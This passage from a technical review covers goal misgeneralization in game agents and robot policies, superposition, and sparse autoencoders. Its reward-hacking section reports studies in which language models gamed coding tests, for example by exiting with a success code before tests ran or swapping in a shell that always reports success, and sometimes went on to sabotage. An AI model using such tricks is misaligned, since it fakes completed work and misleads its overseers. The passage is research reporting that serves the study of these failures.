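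The two games with a correct reward come closer to goal misgeneralization. In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to head for the water. Entering it ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, and training reinforced this behavior because drowning early incurs fewer step penalties than wandering. The models scored badly even in training, with no change of environment, so they had settled on a poor solution rather than misgeneralized a good one. Their behavior could still be described as competent pursuit of the wrong target under a correct reward.

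In Distributional Shift, obstacles move between training and testing. GPT-5-mini, without training, averaged a score of −34.12, where the maximum is about 40. In one episode it reasoned that it was level with a safe gap when it was below a lava tile, and it walked into the lava, which is a loss of skill. RL on the game fixed the problem at every model size. The game offers no other goal that the agent could competently pursue, so the good result is weak evidence about goal misgeneralization.

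### When reward hacking spreads

Much of the recent alarm about language models is about what else they learn when they learn to hack rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that discovered reward hacks in the company's own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training.

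Outsiders could not check the result directly, since Anthropic's models and training environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. The models solved programming problems and earned reward when their code passed the tests. The researchers left three loopholes, including one that let a model end the program with a success code before the tests ran. Some models learned of the loopholes from a prompt that forbade their use. Others had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as fake blog posts, that described the loopholes.

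Hacking was easy to reproduce, but it led to other misbehavior much less consistently. All four models learned to hack in most settings when the prompt described the loopholes. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Averaged over the misalignment tests, the two Olmo 7B runs in the document setting then misbehaved in 12.8% and 10.0% of cases, and the two Olmo 32B runs in about 6%. Most of this misbehavior occurred in a single test, Frame Colleague. One 7B run failed that test 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of one set of general questions.

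Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any RL, an effect the Anthropic team had not seen. Some of the spread may come from training on documents about hacking rather than from being rewarded for it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such effects last. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave badly, another on documents about systems that behave well, and a third on neither. The documents changed the models' answers to questions much like those in the documents, but after reasoning training they made no consistent difference in more realistic chat and agent tests.

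Another team left out the documents and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b by RL on a wide range of hackable coding tasks, where the models had to find the loopholes themselves. The models found many, and GPT-OSS 120b even learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also hacked more often in new environments, especially those resembling the training tasks. But they scored about zero on the six misalignment tests that Anthropic had used, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training too. Telling GPT-OSS 120b during training that hacking was evil and forbidden, while still rewarding it for hacking, did not produce broader misbehaviour either.

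These researchers doubt that their models acquired a general desire for reward. A model with such a desire should look for loopholes wherever reward is available, but theirs often tried one trick in an unfamiliar environment and then stopped. They think the models learned a set of techniques and a mild tendency to use them, though they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more consistent.

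How far reward hacking generalizes also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment with 26 types of exploit in coding problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on the same 371 examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. The two models were about equally able to find exploits when asked to look for them, each finding about 35%. GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use exploits unprompted, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

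Another experiment tested whether small misdeeds lead to larger ones. Researchers had a language model write 8,993 tasks that each stated how the reward would be calculated and made clear that hacking it was forbidden. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to hack the reward on tasks where doing so caused only minor harm. Its hacking rate rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where a successful hack required serious harm. However, the tasks all had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to carry over.

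None of these experiments replicates CoinRun, because their training rewarded or demonstrated the bad behaviour. But as in CoinRun, what a model learns can usually be described in several ways, such as using certain tricks on coding tests or getting reward by any means, and only its behaviour in new situations shows which description is right. So far the narrower descriptions have held up better, at least where the models learned by RL without the documents.

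### Robots that follow the camera angle

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot-control policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It usually learns by imitating demonstrations, so there is no reward to exploit, and the wider definition by Shah and colleagues applies directly. If each task in the demonstrations always comes with the same background or camera angle, the policy can learn to infer the task from the image and ignore the instruction. An experimenter can then pair the instruction with a different background or camera angle, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

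In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did this with two simulated tasks that involve picking up a bowl. Every demonstration of the first task used one camera angle, and every demonstration of the second used another. After training, the researchers swapped the angles. They counted a policy as following the camera if its gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. Each figure below is an average over three training runs.

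| Policy | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Followed the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

The first three policies behave much like the CoinRun agent. They move purposefully, but towards the bowl that the camera angle suggests. SmolVLA also fails most of the swapped trials, but it never goes for the wrong bowl, so its failure is a loss of skill. Success rates alone would not show this difference. The comparison with CoinRun is limited because the last column records only that a policy attempted the wrong task. The policy may have been less competent at that task than the CoinRun agent was at reaching the end of the level.

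The result holds for other cues. In a second simulator, a robot had to place a block on a mat to the left or right, and during training the background colour indicated the correct side. π0 succeeded in 94% of ordinary trials. When the backgrounds were swapped, it followed the background in every trial and succeeded in none. On a physical robot, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour of a cup in 17.5% of swapped trials. When a blue towel in the background gave the same information as the cup, it followed these cues in 100% of swapped trials.

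Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar camera test on their own policy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. The policy never completed the instructed task from the swapped angle, and 73% of the time it performed the task associated with that angle.

The misleading cue can also be a word. In a coffee-making task from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot chooses between two objects, and the test changes the pairings of position and colour that were fixed in the training data. A policy called GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour. Guessing would give 50%, so the policy was reliably choosing the wrong object. It had apparently linked the word "red" to moving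 down, regardless of where the red object was. In the same test, π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped moving, which looks more like a lack of ability than a wrong goal.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that π0's success rate falls from 94.2% on the original tasks to 0% on a benchmark that moves objects around or names a new target. They attribute the drop to visual shortcuts. That is plausible given the other results, but a poor score is not always evidence of a shortcut, and we can't tell from a success rate of zero what the robot was trying to do.

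### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

Xu and colleagues explain the shortcut with information theory. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The entropy H(x | y) measures how much uncertainty about x remains, on average, once y is known. Training a policy to imitate demonstrations pushes its prediction error down towards a floor of H(a | v, ℓ). For a policy that sees only the image, the floor is H(a | v). The gap between the two floors is the price of ignoring the instruction:

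H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The two sides of the equation are equal because both measure the information that the instruction and the action provide about each other when the image is known. The inequality holds because entropy cannot be negative. This information is therefore at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. In robot data, that uncertainty is usually small, because a single instruction covers a whole sequence of images, and an image of a drawer already suggests that the task is to open or close it.

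In the two-bowl experiment, the camera angle identifies the task, so H(ℓ | v) is zero and ignoring the instruction doesn't increase the loss. If the experimenter swapped the angles in 2% of the demonstrations, the proportion that made such a difference in CoinRun, H(ℓ | v) would be about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit if every angle were equally common for both tasks. Ignoring the instruction could then increase the loss by at most 0.14 bits.

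Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues about ambiguous training, this shows that a policy can take the shortcut with little penalty in training, not that it will. Xu and colleagues add that a policy that ignores language is simpler, so training should favour it. But SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations as π0 and did not follow the camera, so whether a policy takes the shortcut also depends on the network and its earlier training.

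Gerigk and colleagues looked inside the policies to see where they differ. They compared a policy's internal state h in a swapped trial with its average states in the two ordinary situations, one with the same instruction (c_task) and one with the same camera angle (c_cue):

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive m means the state is closer to the one the camera angle would normally produce. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, m closely tracked how often the policy followed the camera angle. The researchers then blocked the policy's access to the image or to the instruction, one layer at a time. In the three policies they examined, visual information moved the state towards the misleading task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to move it back, while in π0 this correction was weak or absent.

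Neither size nor general ability protected a policy from this failure. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0. When the researchers rebuilt it around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried, the new policy rarely succeeded and often followed the camera. Fine-tuning on a few narrow tasks was enough to make several of these models stop following instructions they already understood.

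### What carried over from CoinRun

The failure seen in the CoinRun agent also occurred in robot-control models. The CoinRun agent could not be given instructions, but these models receive the correct goal in writing at every step and still act on something else. The evidence for language models is much weaker. In Gopher, an ambiguous prompt can produce a harmless version of the failure, and InstructGPT may not be an example. The later experiments either involve a flawed reward or offer no rival goal, so they don't test the claim in its original form.

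The explanation carried over better than one might expect for such different systems. In both cases, training provided little or no way to tell the goals apart, and the outcome depended on which cue was easier for the network to use. That cue is as hard to predict for robot policies as it was for maze agents.

The evidence that more varied training helps is encouraging but indirect. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on 10,000 demonstrations in which the target was chosen at random from four objects, so the policy could not infer the instruction from the image. Even without the researchers' own improvements, the policy succeeded in 88% of trials with familiar objects in new layouts. A policy that ignored the instruction would have picked the right object about a quarter of the time. It succeeded in 56% of trials with unfamiliar objects, so varied training taught the policy to use the instruction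 but not always to understand a new one.

Earlier training on varied robot data has a less reliable effect. In the block-placing task, SmolVLA never followed the background, but a copy without that earlier training always did. Even with the earlier training, SmolVLA succeeded in only 5% of swapped trials, and π0 followed the background every time despite similar earlier training. Gerigk and colleagues got better results without collecting new data. They continually disrupted the visual features that reveal the task, so that the instruction became the more reliable cue. This raised π0's success with swapped camera angles from 0% to 48%, though for π0.5 it failed in one of three training runs. There is still no equivalent of the experiment that made the CoinRun result so convincing, which would mean training a series of otherwise identical models with 0%, 2%, 10% and more of the demonstrations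 swapped.

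## Features and mixed-meaning units in small networks

Researchers often can't tell what an agent has learned from its behaviour alone, so they also look inside the network. Work on image classifiers had already shown that many units don't have a single meaning, which makes networks harder to interpret.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the classifier InceptionV1, showed a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the same network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron does not seem to detect something cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic units like this make a network hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them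 stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues also found a case where the mixing did not look accidental. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that cleanly detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

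### Objects inside a CoinRun agent

Later in 2020, an overlapping team applied similar methods to a CoinRun agent. They trained a convolutional network for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only one level in 200. The network had no memory and received one image at a time, with the agent's velocity drawn in the top left corner as two grey squares. Because only the coin earns reward, the network's value output was roughly its estimated probability of finishing the level.

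The team began with attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. They applied it to the third of the five convolutional layers, because they found few interpretable features in the others. If A is the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network, up to the value estimate, then

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The formula raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the estimate along the way. The entries sum to F(A) − F(0). A positive entry means that the activation raised the estimate, and a negative one that it lowered it.

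A small example shows why the integral is needed. Suppose F equals a single activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the activation is 3. The slope at 3 is zero, which would make the activation seem irrelevant. But the slope is 1 over the first third of the path from 0 to 3, so the integral is 1/3 and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole output.

The layer has 32 channels, each with an activation at many positions in the image. The team collected attributions from a few thousand game images in a table, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each row as a sum of non-negative multiples of a few fixed patterns. Each pattern is a direction in the layer's activations, and most of these directions lay close to a single channel. The team labeled each direction by looking at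 the patches of game images that activated it most strongly.

In one scene that the team chose as an illustration, four directions were enough for a readable picture. They responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and "agent or enemy moving right". Coins generally raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it. The team also factorized the activations themselves into 16 directions. Some got clean labels, such as "Coin", and others got mixed ones, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "Velocity info or left edge of screen". Even the coin direction also responded to the velocity square when the agent was running right at full speed. This probably did little harm, because coins never appear in the left half of the image and the square is always in the top left corner, so later layers could tell the two apart by position.

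These mixtures are less striking than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, since a saw and a platform might look alike in a 64 by 64 image. The team suspected that the network recognized objects by small configurations of pixels. The labels still helped explain some of the network's mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin direction. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the grey-blue agent, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw direction.

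Finding a coin detector does not show what the agent values. The team noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same result in training. Langosco and colleagues later separated these cues by moving the coin, and found that their agent's critic relied on the end of the level.

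### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check their labels, the team edited the network's weights. For a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Because these directions lie close to single channels, this is almost the same as cutting one channel's connections to the next layer. The team then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed.

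| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made the agent far more likely to hit buzzsaws and left its other skills intact. This is much better evidence than a label because it shows that the agent uses the direction to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit was almost as specific, but it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

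The edited agent still did much better than the original agent when the buzzsaws were invisible. The edit raised the failure rate by 12.39 percentage points and invisibility raised it by 31.83, so the edit had about 39% of the effect of invisibility. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50%, and the team could not get further without damaging other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The buzzsaw feature may be spread over several channels, as the car feature is in InceptionV1, or separate detectors may respond to different signs of a saw. The experiment doesn't show which is true, but in either case a correctly labelled unit can be only part of how a network detects something.

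### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the layer with the clearest features detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorized combinations of colours. The game also follows a few simple rules, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops interpretable features for one level of description, such as objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. They reasoned that a network trained on data with little variety can memorize instead of developing features that also work in new situations.

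They tested this by training agents on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then separately rated eight features of each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The figures below are averages over the two networks, and the ratings are also averaged over the two raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
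|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly throughout a level, as if it had memorized how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Interpretability clearly improved overall with more training levels, but it did not improve between 100 and 1,000 levels, even though performance on new levels did.

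The interpretability ratings are not very reliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The team called the process subjective and noisy. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but could guess from how smooth the value estimates looked. The team also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

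Another of their experiments suggests that diverse training data is not enough by itself to make features interpretable. Adjusting random noise until it strongly activates a chosen neuron in InceptionV1 often produces a recognizable object, but in the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour. The clouds remained after the team retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork. They suspected that CoinRun requires so little vision that simple pixel shortcuts still worked. If so, varied data makes features interpretable only where the network must handle that variety to do the task.

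### Storing two features in one number

The CoinRun team had no list of the network's true features to check against, and neither did Olah and colleagues. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and the model then tries to recover the input:

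reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

When the features are nearly always present, a model with two hidden dimensions stores the two most important features and drops the rest. When five equally important features are each present only 5% of the time, it stores all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

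The simplest case has two features and a single hidden number, h. With weights of 1 and −1 and offsets of zero, h = x₁ − x₂, and the model reconstructs the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is absent (0) or present (1), there are four possible inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden number h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
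| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The model recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone, but when both are present they cancel out and the model loses both. With graded values, the loss can be partial. For example, features of 0.8 and 0.3 come back as 0.5 and 0.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate when sharing a unit between two features reduces error. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If they share a unit, the model gets both wrong when both are present, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the model instead uses weights of 1 and 0, it keeps the first feature and ignores the second. It then makes an error whenever the second is present, so the expected squared error is p.

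If p is 5%, sharing fails on 0.25% of inputs, with an expected error of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Ignoring the second feature fails on 5% of inputs, with an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. A network that ignores the second feature could do slightly better by using its offset to guess the feature's average instead of zero. Its error would then be p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and sharing would have the lower error only for p below one third. For rare features this makes almost no difference.

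The same example shows a limit of linear probes. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. At p = 5%, the readout with a ReLU explains about 95%. A mediocre score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reproduced the basic results of Elhage and colleagues. The Redwood group also found that the conditions under which features share dimensions depend a good deal on which activation function replaces the ReLU, so the exact thresholds should not be expected to hold in other networks.

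### What makes units mixed

The hidden number in the example is a polysemantic unit, since it is positive for one feature and negative for the other. To see whether neurons also become mixed when they have to compute something, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Two neurons can compute one feature's absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the model could handle only 20 features if features did not share neurons.

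The amount of mixing depended on how rare the features were. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed, and at 0.1% all of them were highly mixed. Between these extremes, the same layer contained both single-feature and mixed neurons, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Many neurons combined one main feature with weaker ones, so they looked less mixed than they were when judged by their strongest activations. The CoinRun labels were based on each direction's strongest activations, so they may also understate the mixing.

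However, a mixed unit is not proof of superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions another cause: the feature directions may be rotated relative to the neurons. If two neurons store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues describe a further cause, which can occur even when a network has more neurons than it needs. The random starting weights may happen to favour the same neuron for several features, and training may then leave them there. The CoinRun team did not test whether their 32 channels held more than 32 features, so any of these causes could explain their mixed labels.

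Small networks may in fact need little superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses. They did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

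F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective number of features, F, equals 10 if ten features are equally active, and less if some dominate. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, F was no larger than the number of neurons, even when the researchers compressed the networks. They think this is because these tasks' inputs are not sparse. Many games also involve only a few kinds of objects, which are on screen much of the time, so a game agent may be a poor place to look for superposition. Researchers have also begun to apply SAEs to game agents, for instance in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but that alone does not show that the agents have more features than neurons.

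### Predictions for large models

The toy model implies that units should be most mixed where features are numerous and rare, as they are in language. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. By the calculation above, if two features each occur one time in a million, sharing causes 500,000 times less error than dropping one of them.

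*Toy Models of Superposition* lists observations that fit its toy model. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, and deeper layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In language models, neurons in the first layer are often extremely polysemantic. But researchers made these observations before building the toy model, so they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

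Elhage and colleagues made a riskier prediction that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models, which appear to include DeepSeek's V4-Pro, use only a small fraction of their neurons for each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. The researchers left open whether greater size alone would reduce superposition. A larger model has more neurons, but it may also learn more rare features that use them.

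If the diversity hypothesis is right, foundation models should have more interpretable features than any CoinRun agent, because they train on far more varied data. The CoinRun team hoped that their methods would therefore get easier to apply as tasks became more complex. This prediction and the prediction of more mixed units can both be true if the interpretable features are directions that do not line up with individual neurons. In the CoinRun agent they nearly did line up, and a factorization into fewer directions than channels was enough to find them. Such a factorization cannot separate features that outnumber the neurons, so testing both predictions in a language model requires a method that can.

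## Mixed-meaning units in language and multimodal models

Polysemantic units are easy to find in large models but hard to count. The count depends on what a researcher treats as a unit, how different two meanings must be to be considered separate, and how strong a response must be to matter. Published measurements differ on all three.

### How mixed the units are

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured polysemanticity in GPT-2 by listing the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in a dataset, then comparing the lists. For film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the lists overlapped by more than 60%, where unrelated lists would overlap by about 30%. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to writing about films would appear in both lists and count as polysemantic.

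Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used concepts that differ more. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their units were the coordinates of its hidden state, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the listed units appeared in all four lists. For the 14 subject categories of another dataset, nearly 9% appeared in all 14 lists. Random lists of 80 from the layer's 2,304 units would almost never have a unit in common. However, a unit that is highly active on every input would appear in every list, whether or not it represents any of the concepts.

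A unit may also respond weakly to one concept and strongly to another, so its activation still distinguishes them. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore scored how well each unit separates the concepts, from 0 if all concepts produce the same activations to 1 if the activations never overlap. The average score was between 0.31 and 0.41 on their five datasets, so most units separated the concepts poorly.

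*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring a unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. In a study, 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and majority votes matched the score 79% of the time. The researchers applied the score to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. In each of the five places they tested, the best original unit scored 0.01 out of a maximum of 1.

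That number probably exaggerates the mixing. The score rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, so a unit that is rarely inactive gets a moderate weight on almost every image. Its score then approaches the average similarity of unrelated images. This shows that CLIP's units are unselective, which is not quite the same as having several distinct meanings.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied a stricter test to robot-control models. They named a unit after a concept, such as the gripper closing next, only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the unit fired, including in robot runs not used to choose the name. In OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, no neuron or hidden-state coordinate passed. A unit can fail because it has several meanings or because its one meaning is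 not on the researchers' list. In two other policies, some single coordinates in the part of the network that produces movements did track a direction of movement, so the degree of mixing varies.

None of these studies estimates what share of a large model's neurons is polysemantic. "Most" is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition would explain the mixing and also suggests a way to undo it. If a layer stores many features as overlapping directions, and only a few are present at a time, a second network might learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. Given an activation vector x, it computes

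z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The encoder (first line) turns x into a code z with one number for each SAE feature. There are usually many times more SAE features than coordinates in x. The decoder (second line) multiplies each feature's direction by its number in z and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes a code with many or large nonzero numbers. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise shrinking z and lengthening the directions could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

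Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the second feature is present at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's value is not enough to identify the feature, because the third feature at the same strength would also set it to −1. An encoder that has learned the three directions takes the dot product of the activation with each and gets −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

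The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the code (1, 3, 1) gives the same reconstruction as the correct code, but its penalty is 5λ instead of 2λ. The penalty therefore favors the correct code, but it also shrinks it, because the loss is lowest at a strength of 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. Newer designs such as TopK avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest numbers in the code.

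Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, credit two early teams with showing that sparse autoencoders work on small transformers, where they found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Anthropic and OpenAI then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, using dictionaries of millions of features. Much of the excitement arose because each feature seemed to have a single meaning and could be used to control a model.

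In the CLIP study, for example, the researchers attached their autoencoder to LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of one feature that responds to pencils, the poem turned into one about pencils. They also asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word while they raised one feature after another. The word's average similarity to the images that activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and words score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283.

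The experimenter chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, so finding millions of SAE features does not show that a model stores millions of features in superposition. The CLIP study also trained autoencoders with exactly as many features as the layer has coordinates. In these, the best feature already scored between 0.57 and 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the best original unit, and about 90% of the features in one such autoencoder scored better than the original units. Larger dictionaries raised the best score further. Much of the improvement therefore requires no more features than coordinates, so it cannot show that the layer had too few coordinates for its features.

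### Whether the features belong to the network

An autoencoder returns features for any input, and it can reconstruct the input well without finding the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 100 coordinates. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another popular design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, even though its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. They found almost exclusively the most common features.

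Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked how demanding these tests are by applying them to deliberately weakened autoencoders. One version kept the feature directions fixed at random values. Another allowed them to move only slightly from random starting points. A third kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values, which largely determined when each feature would fire. The researchers trained these autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens per autoencoder.

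| Test | Fully trained | Crippled |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that the tests are lenient, but they don't prove that fully trained features are meaningless. The version with slightly movable directions was also only partly random, because each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard set of tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

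The features may also depend on the random seed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and propose a more stable design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and its own seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

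The unstable features mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones.

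Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, but each run divides that region differently. This would happen if the network stores something as a position in a plane, where no pair of axes is more correct than another. Shi and colleagues describe a possible example, in which language models appear to arrange days of the week and months in circles, and editing a model's position on such a circle changes its answers. If this explains the unstable features, part of the instability comes from assuming that every feature is a single direction.

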